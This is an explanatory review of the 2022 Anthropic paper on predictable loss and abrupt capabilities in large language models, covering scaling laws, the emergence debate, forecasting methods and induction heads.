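# "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models": smooth loss, abrupt capabilities and the policy argument of Ganguli et al. (2022)

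## The paper and its first claim: average loss is predictable

Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) discusses how large language models change as developers make them larger, and what companies and governments should do in response. It argues that before training a bigger model, a developer can forecast quite closely how well the model will predict text on average, but has no comparable way to forecast which skills it will have, what people will type into it, or what it will write back.

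Deep Ganguli, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, all of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the paper. Ganguli ran the experiments, and Clark built the main policy arguments. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in February 2022 and presented it that June at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They claim that only the whole picture is new, and that is about right. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had already described the predictable side and warned that smooth improvements in average error "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Five of its authors, including Amodei, later contributed to the Anthropic paper.

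The paper makes four claims about large generative models:

- Smooth general capability scaling: as developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together, its average error falls predictably, and its results on many tasks improve on average.
- Abrupt specific capability scaling: performance on a single task, such as arithmetic or programming, can stay low over a wide range of scale and then rise sharply.
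- Open-ended inputs: people can type anything into a model, so a skill or a flaw may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask for it.
- Open-ended outputs: even for a known input, the developer cannot foresee what the model will write.

The first claim has the most evidence behind it, and the other three get much of their interest from the contrast with it.

### What loss measures

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word; in the data that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. The model computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training gradually adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text get higher probabilities.

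Loss is the average error of these predictions, measured in nats. The error at each position in a text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The error is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 2.30 when p is one tenth. Giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would produce a loss of 10.8. No model can reach a loss of zero, because earlier text does not fully determine the next token.

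Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Researchers usually estimate it as six operations per parameter per training token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. "Scale" covers compute, parameters and tokens.

### The power law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law in the number of parameters:

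L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, with N₀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

They found laws of the same form for data and for compute. The constant in each depends on how one splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is more interesting because it determines how much a given increase in data or compute lowers the loss.

| What grows | Exponent | Constant | Effect of a tenfold increase on loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
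| Parameters | 0.076 | 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters | about 16% lower |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens | about 20% lower |
| Compute, optimally spent | 0.050 | 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days | about 11% lower |

The first row comes from 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84. By the formula, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.83 nats, and one with a billion has 2.38. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right next token rises from about 6% to about 9%. Halving the loss would take some 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns are small and diminishing, but they diminish at a steady rate, so on a chart with logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line that a developer can extend to larger models. Prediction is also easier because little else affects loss much. At a fixed number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width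 to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss.

The line stays straight only if data and compute grow along with the model. Suppose a developer has only 22 billion tokens of text. By the data law, loss cannot fall below about 2.1 nats however large the model, because a big enough network begins to fit the peculiarities of its training text. The parameter law predicts 1.99 nats for a model of ten billion parameters, but the model cannot reach that loss with so little text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a penalty. Compute has to rise as well, since both a larger model and a longer text require more operations.

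It proved harder to settle how best to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size, recommending that ten times the compute go into a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times the tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd beside the table, where data has the larger exponent. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that large models learned more from each token, so it was more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

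In March 2022, a month after the Anthropic paper came out, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) revised this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. The results differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used a single learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of parameter updates during training) for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens. Many developers now train small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens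 per parameter, because a small model costs less to run after training.

The revision doesn't contradict the first claim, since loss is predictable under either training recipe. But it shows that a scaling law describes a particular way of training. Two careful teams fitted different laws, and developers who followed the earlier one built models that were too large for their data.

### How well the forecasts have held up

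The evidence that loss is predictable has become stronger since 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code. But OpenAI kept the model's size and compute secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the exercise.

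A more open test came in 2026 from Marin, a project that publishes its models and training recipes. The team reports, on the page for marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast that it registered in advance for its largest run, a model of 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss. The exponent also looks stable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys studies that fit a pure power law of loss against compute and finds that nearly all arrive at about 0.05, the value in Kaplan and colleagues' work.

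How accurately loss can be predicted depends on the forecaster's skill and on how far the forecast extrapolates. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of training settings at each size. With four settings per size they saw no law, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Small models are sensitive to their settings, and a badly tuned one gives a misleading point on the curve. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts loss less well as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target grows. That paper proposes a rival formula, so its authors had some interest in the result, but it is what one would expect of a curve with no theory behind it. Kaplan and colleagues said they had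 no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. They also calculated that the laws must break down somewhere around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, because the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

An appendix to the Anthropic paper lists several uses for a loss curve within those limits. A developer can work out the lowest loss achievable on a given budget, and so what a large model would cost. A team can check whether a change to the architecture that helps in small trials still helps at large scale, and move its engineers to other work if it doesn't. The curve also helps with debugging, because when a bigger model fails to beat a smaller one, something has gone wrong, often with numerical precision or data quality. Researchers can compare models of different sizes fairly, for instance by finding that a rival's improvement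 helps about as much as a 10% increase in size. More speculatively, they can guess whether more scale might produce abilities that small models lack.

### From loss to tasks

That last use depends on the second half of "smooth general capability scaling", the idea that lower loss goes with better results on tasks. The evidence for this half is weaker. In a footnote, Ganguli and colleagues say that neither the fall in loss nor its average correlation with performance implies smooth progress on any one task. This is generally true of averages. If a hundred skills each appear suddenly, but at a hundred different model sizes, the average score climbs steadily. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, where you can't identify the particular inventions behind growth from the smooth total.

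In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models that took 20 times less compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict. They had chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already scored at least ten points above chance. This is a reasonable way to get a clean signal, but it excludes tasks on which small models still guess at random, where surprises are most likely.

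In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, went up and down, followed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or improved suddenly. Changing only the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data appeared better for a task.

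Other attempts to forecast task performance have been more successful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, with an average error below three percentage points for budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used to fit it. This paper, too, fits the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, after setting aside the 15 hardest problems. So a developer can often forecast performance on a task once models have begun to manage it, but these studies hardly test whether a developer can forecast when they will begin.

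### The film-rating experiment

Ganguli and colleagues ran a small experiment to show how a smooth trend on a real task might matter financially. They chose film recommendation, which has obvious commercial value, and used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings, from one to five, that some 6,000 people gave to some 4,000 films. The task is to predict how a person would rate a film they have not yet rated.

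They did no special training for it. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation, listed up to 500 of that person's past ratings, named a new film, and stopped just before the rating. The researchers then read off the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens 1 to 5 and took the weighted average as its prediction. This is a zero-shot set-up, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples from other people. (They tried adding some, with shorter lists of ratings for each person, and the results were much worse.)

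They scored the predictions on 10,000 held-out ratings by root mean square error, which is roughly the typical miss in rating points, with large misses counting extra. Random guessing gives 1.91. The smallest model scored 1.06, somewhat worse than the 0.98 of a simple baseline that predicts each film's average rating for everybody. Error fell smoothly with model size, and the largest model scored 0.94, somewhat better than the baseline. The best specialised system scored 0.82. The result is still surprising for models that nobody had built to recommend films, and Ganguli and colleagues note that the models were given about a hundredth as much of the rating data as the specialised system.

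They extended the trend and calculated that a language model used this way would match the best specialised system at 800 trillion parameters. The largest dense model that any company had announced by then, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion, about 1/1,500 as many. They concluded that nobody was likely to sell recommendations from such a model for several years, and that doing so might not be worth the cost even then.

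The estimate of 800 trillion parameters is not very reliable. It extrapolates a short trend over more than three orders of magnitude, and Ganguli et al. add that a better algorithm could shift the whole curve. But the decision does not depend on the exact number. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the developer would still need eight trillion parameters to match a specialised system that already exists.

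This is why Ganguli and colleagues think a scaling trend can guide investment even when it shows that the investment isn't worthwhile. Much research requires an open-ended sum for an uncertain result. With a scaling trend, a developer can roughly estimate the cost of a result before paying for it, and a few small runs may be enough to show that the cost would be absurd. They suggest that a similar experiment with a model trained specifically on film ratings might have justified the expense. Either way, the developer would know roughly how much it costs to reach a given average error, but not which people or films the model would get badly wrong.

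## Abrupt capabilities, and whether the jumps are real

The Anthropic paper's second claim is that single skills can appear abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues support it with three examples from other teams' published results.

The first example is GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI described in 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums of two three-digit numbers right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The second example is DeepMind's Gopher family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The third example is a set of Google models that write short computer programs. The share of their programs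 that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

The curves have few points near the apparent jumps. GPT-3 had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold gap, and Gopher had none between 7 and 280 billion, a 40-fold gap. A score could climb steadily across either gap and still look like a jump on the chart. The program-writing models are closer together in size, but they also show the mildest jump, since the success rate roughly doubled when the number of parameters doubled.

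A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon the name still commonly used. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and it collects dozens of cases. The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion.

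Their most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google then scored well above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design. GPT-3's developers were a capable team, but after seeing no improvement with scale, they underestimated what more scale would do.

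### How a smooth average leaves room for a jump

Ganguli and colleagues explain that smooth loss and abrupt skills can coexist because any one task is "a tiny slice of a model's output probability distribution". Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.1. The model's typical probability for the right token rises from 5% to 90%, which is the difference between lacking the skill and having it. Average loss falls by only 2.9/100,000, or 0.000029 nats. Marin's loss forecast was accurate to within 0.2%, but even an error of that size is more than a hundred times larger than this drop, so the new skill would not be detectable in the average loss.

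Ganguli et al. also compare capabilities to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Both arguments show that jumps are possible, but not that they happen or that a developer who measured the skill directly could not predict one.

People use "abrupt" for three different properties. A rise is steep if most of it happens over a narrow range of scale. It is discontinuous if the score jumps with no intermediate values, however closely spaced the models are. It is unpredictable if nobody could have forecast it from smaller models. A steep rise can be easy to forecast, and a slow one can surprise people who weren't measuring it. The three examples are good evidence of steepness. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that capabilities can appear "abruptly and discontinuously", but the 13-fold and 40-fold gaps between model sizes are too wide to show discontinuity. Whether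 the jumps were unpredictable depends on what else researchers could have measured in the small models.

### The scoring objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) presents the main objection to the claim that capabilities appear abruptly. It argues that many reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model earns a point only when every token of its answer is right, steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in ability.

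The addition figures make a handy illustration. Assume that an answer has three digits, that the model needs all three, and that it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then scores p³, and one can work backwards from the published scores:

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Implied share of digits right | Implied loss per digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 6 billion | under 1% | under 22% | above 1.54 nats |
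| 13 billion | 8% | 43% | 0.84 nats |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% | 0.07 nats |

A rise from 22% to 43% to 93% looks much less mysterious than one from 1% to 8% to 80%. The assumptions are rough, because many of the answers have four digits and errors within an answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede about their own version of the model.

But all-or-nothing marking doesn't account for the whole jump in addition. Even after correcting for it, addition improved much faster than prediction in general. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the implied loss per digit falls by a factor of 11, however many digits one assumes. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, average loss falls by about 18% over the same range.

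Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They gave the GPT-3 family two arithmetic tasks and kept the models' answers fixed while changing the marking. Instead of exact matches they used token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test questions, and found that even the smallest models beat chance. This matters because a model that gets 22% of digits right will produce a perfect five-digit answer about once in 2,000 attempts, so on a test of a few hundred questions it will probably score zero. (They had only four sizes of GPT-3 to work with, though, which is as thin a basis for "smooth" as for "sudden".)

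Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models. A family of small networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but when the researchers counted only pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

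This is strong evidence that the way answers are scored can create an apparent jump, and that it did so in many published cases. It isn't evidence that all jumps are artefacts, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this.

### Replies to it

One reply to the charge that the steepness is an illusion is that people often need the exact answer. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, edit distance treats the answer as nearly right because only one token is wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Similarly, one bad character can stop a program from running. For the user, and for anyone worried about what a user could do with the model, usefulness can therefore rise steeply while the underlying probabilities improve gradually. This doesn't undermine Schaeffer's advice that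 forecasters track a measure that gives partial credit.

Berti and colleagues also object to the threshold in the BIG-Bench analysis. Part of that analysis divides a model family's total improvement by its typical step from one model to the next, and counts a case as emergent only if the result is above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. Berti and colleagues add that some tasks jump under partial credit too, including French-to-English translation measured by BLEU. The translation case is weak, however, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when a model makes slightly more errors per token.

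Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise, and a curve that looks smooth afterwards is less useful if nobody can predict where on it the model becomes competent.

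*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct test of whether the jumps are real. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests. Their curves have far fewer gaps than the 2022 examples because they plotted scores against loss rather than size and had many copies of each model. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance level until loss reached about 2.2 nats and then began to climb. The three model sizes followed the same curve.

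Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. This counts against the view that continuous scoring always removes emergence. However, the scores rise gradually rather than jump once loss falls below 2.2 nats. That figure also depends on their mixture of English and Chinese text and how they split it into tokens, so another developer couldn't simply adopt it.

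Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues review, found a sharper threshold. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after it had seen each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in loss, which is a continuous measure.

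### How common jumps are

In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues estimated from their own experience that jumps occur in only a minority of tasks but "are not especially rare". They called the estimate anecdotal and asked for a systematic study.

Lourie and colleagues come closest to measuring how often jumps occur. They re-examined 46 tasks and found that 28 (61%) scaled irregularly. Of the five irregular patterns they describe, only breakthroughs, which follow an S-shaped curve, resemble what Ganguli and colleagues had in mind. The share of tasks in that set with jumps must therefore be below 61%, which is consistent with the 2022 estimate but does not confirm it.

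Some of the irregularity also comes from how experiments are set up, so a task does not have a single scaling curve. Lourie and colleagues compared two research teams' results on the same ten tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's scores went up and down as scale increased while the other's followed a clean trend, perhaps because the teams offered different numbers of answer choices. On a reading-comprehension test, one team found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.

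In a much larger survey, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public leaderboard results for thousands of models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition like those in the classic examples on any of them. But they fitted smooth curves to the combined results of models from different developers. If each family of models jumps at a different size, that method will make the jumps look like a gradual rise.

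### Luck between training runs

Almost all of these studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds at each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could therefore get a smooth curve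 or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

The one truly sudden change was that highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so a threshold estimated from a single series of models would tend to be too high.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, repeating this with 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored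 at or above chance (25%). With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. A model three times larger consistently scored around chance or better with only 10%.

All-or-nothing marking did not cause the clusters. When Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, the losses for the 10% mixture still had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text formed one smooth hump across the same 80 runs. These results reproduce the Anthropic paper's contrast within a single model size, since luck barely affects average loss but can heavily affect a specific skill.

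The experiment used small models, which the researchers damaged and retrained rather than training from scratch, and most of the "skill" it measured was producing a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Nobody has shown that models with hundreds of billions of parameters vary as much from seed to seed. If they do, the weather comparison is better than it first looked, because a developer could forecast the chance that a training run acquires a skill, as one forecasts rain, but would usually train only one such model and have to accept the result.

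### Forecasting a task before models can do it

Du's thresholds suggest that developers could forecast skills from loss, which they can already predict well. In their paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar finding that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities at equal loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. But developers still can't tell from this which skills will appear at a loss that no model has yet reached.

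The condition about data matters. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models from six families, trained on different data, by their loss on general web text. The ranking agreed poorly with the models' results on six hard reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Their alternative is to have a model read a worked solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each step. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps when it reaches them. A combination of such measures, chosen on other tests, raised the correlation to 0.81. Patel and colleagues also used the measures to extrapolate accuracy from early in a training run to a point with 18 times the compute, and the error was about half that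 of existing methods. This is the most promising approach to forecasting performance on tasks where models still score at chance level, which earlier forecasts left out, because it can detect progress before test scores improve.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of using a formula. The network takes a model's scores over the first fifth of a training run, together with the model's probabilities on individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula the true future loss. The network's 80% ranges were also about right, containing 77.6% of the results.

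However, when most scores hardly move, a forecaster can miss every jump and still have a low average error. On MMLU, the formula was off by 3.6 points, while always guessing the average score from the training data would have been off by 3.9. These methods have made task scores more predictable than they were in 2022, but a proper test of the second claim would be to take the tasks that did jump and count how many of the forecasts predicted it.

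Forecasts from scale are also less reliable when the models come from different developers or different years. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for some 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked how many later models exceeded it. On four benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In mathematics, the top 2% score for the same amount of compute kept rising over time.

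Zhang and colleagues also found that models with only pre-training scored far below the line in mathematics and in following instructions, but close to it on a test of broad knowledge. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a product, accounts for much of the difference. Ganguli and colleagues' examples compared models of different sizes within one family. A sudden gain between successive commercial models is much weaker evidence of abrupt scaling, because the developer has usually changed the data and post-training as well as the size.

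## Induction heads: a sudden change during training

The studies of abrupt capabilities mostly plot a model's scores against its size or loss and look for a jump. In March 2022, a month after the Anthropic paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, connected a jump to particular parts of the network. It showed that language models suddenly get better at in-context learning early in training, just as a small circuit called an induction head forms. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. Ganguli, Clark and Amodei are among the paper's 26 authors, and they had called for this kind of close study of a jump in their earlier paper.

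### How the circuit works

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. At first the vector describes only that token, and each layer adds information to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position so far. It gives a high weight (or "attends") to positions whose keys match the query well, and copies information from them into the current position. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately.

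Suppose that a text mentions "Mrs Dursley", and a few sentences later the model reaches another "Mrs" and has to predict the next token. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Dursley", it adds a record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the new "Mrs" with these records. The match is at "Dursley", so it attends there.
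3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability that the model gives to "Dursley".

The circuit doesn't store any fact about the Dursleys and works for any two tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for it by giving a model a sequence of random tokens repeated several times. They look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one in the previous repetition and raise that token's probability. Because the sequence is random, a head can't pass the test by picking a plausible word.

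A one-layer model cannot form this circuit. Its heads compute each match only from the two tokens involved, and the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it. An earlier layer has to add that information. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite a later proof that two layers are necessary unless the model's vectors are exponentially larger.

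### The phase change

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues took the loss at the 500th token of a text and subtracted the loss at the 50th, averaging over 10,000 examples. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

The study covered 34 models, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at intervals during training. In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss between positions 50 and 500 was less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. A drop of 0.15 nats means that the model's typical probability for the right token is 16% higher at position 500 than at position 50, and a drop of 0.4 nats means that it is about 50% higher.

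Induction heads formed in the same interval, and the loss curve showed a small bump, a stretch in which loss fell faster than just before or just after. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. In large models it comes 1–2% of the way through training. (They put it somewhat earlier in their small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

Individual predictions changed as one would expect from a copying circuit. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

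### A jump over time, at almost every size

The phase change happens during training, whereas the jumps in arithmetic and exam scores appeared between smaller and larger models. Both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model go through it and end up with a drop of about 0.4 nats, so the phase change can't explain why only the larger versions of GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

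The only size threshold for induction heads is between one layer and two. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that one-layer models do not follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that the lack of induction heads may be the reason.

The phase change is also unusual because it is visible in the average loss. A rarely used skill barely affects the average, but ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a circuit that copies them improves many predictions. The bump in the loss curve need not make final loss harder to forecast, because scaling laws usually compare models late in training, long after every model with at least two layers has gone through the change. Loss can therefore vary smoothly with model size even if each model changed suddenly during training.

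### Whether induction heads cause the improvement

Induction heads and the changes that appear alongside them may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to combine its layers, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Nearly all the models were also trained on the same text in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many models, though a set of small models trained only on books went through the change too. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in training settings that would explain the phase change, although in the small models the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

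To get beyond correlation, they altered the network so that a single layer could do the job. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

new key at j = σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁

Training adjusts α separately for each head, and σ(α) is always between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now contain information about "Mrs" without an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains why an experiment on training is useful here. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that point, but not that the ability developed because the head formed.

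The researchers also ran more than 50,000 "ablations", in which they set one head's output to zero but kept later heads attending to the same positions as before. In small models made only of attention heads, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually increased the measured in-context learning, apparently because it worsened ordinary predictions and left more for context to improve. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer that relies on its output.

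Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The last column may slightly overstate the evidence on the large models. The researchers did no ablations on these models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, and the interval between snapshots doubled each time. For most of the large models, the snapshots around the phase change fall at roughly 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was taken during the change. These snapshots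 show that something changed between 2 and 9 billion tokens, but the evidence that it changed suddenly comes mainly from the small models.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers also found heads that pass the random-token test but do something more abstract. One attends to the corresponding word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another handles lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same pair of categories. These heads make it plausible that the copying circuit has broader uses, but the researchers picked them out by hand, and these few examples don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

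Even if the score stays steady after the phase change, the heads producing it may change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Of the heads that were either among the first to pass a test for induction or passed it at the end of training, only about a third were in both groups. This figure is rough because the circuits contained only a handful of heads and the training snapshots were far apart.

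Two outside replications appeared with the original paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his team reliably found the circuit in two-layer models without MLP layers. Removing the previous-token head increased the loss, and replacing its attention with an exact "look one back" rule avoided 99% of that increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65%, and allowing it to match two preceding tokens added another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found heads that fit the definition in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These results support the description of the circuit but do not test whether it accounts for most in-context learning in large models.

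### Copying and learning from examples

"In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and the model has to do the same for a new word. Few-shot accuracy is the share of these answers that the model gets right, whereas Olsson's score measures how much better the model predicts later parts of an ordinary text than earlier parts. A model could improve its score on Olsson's measure just by getting better at repeating names. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose this broader measure.

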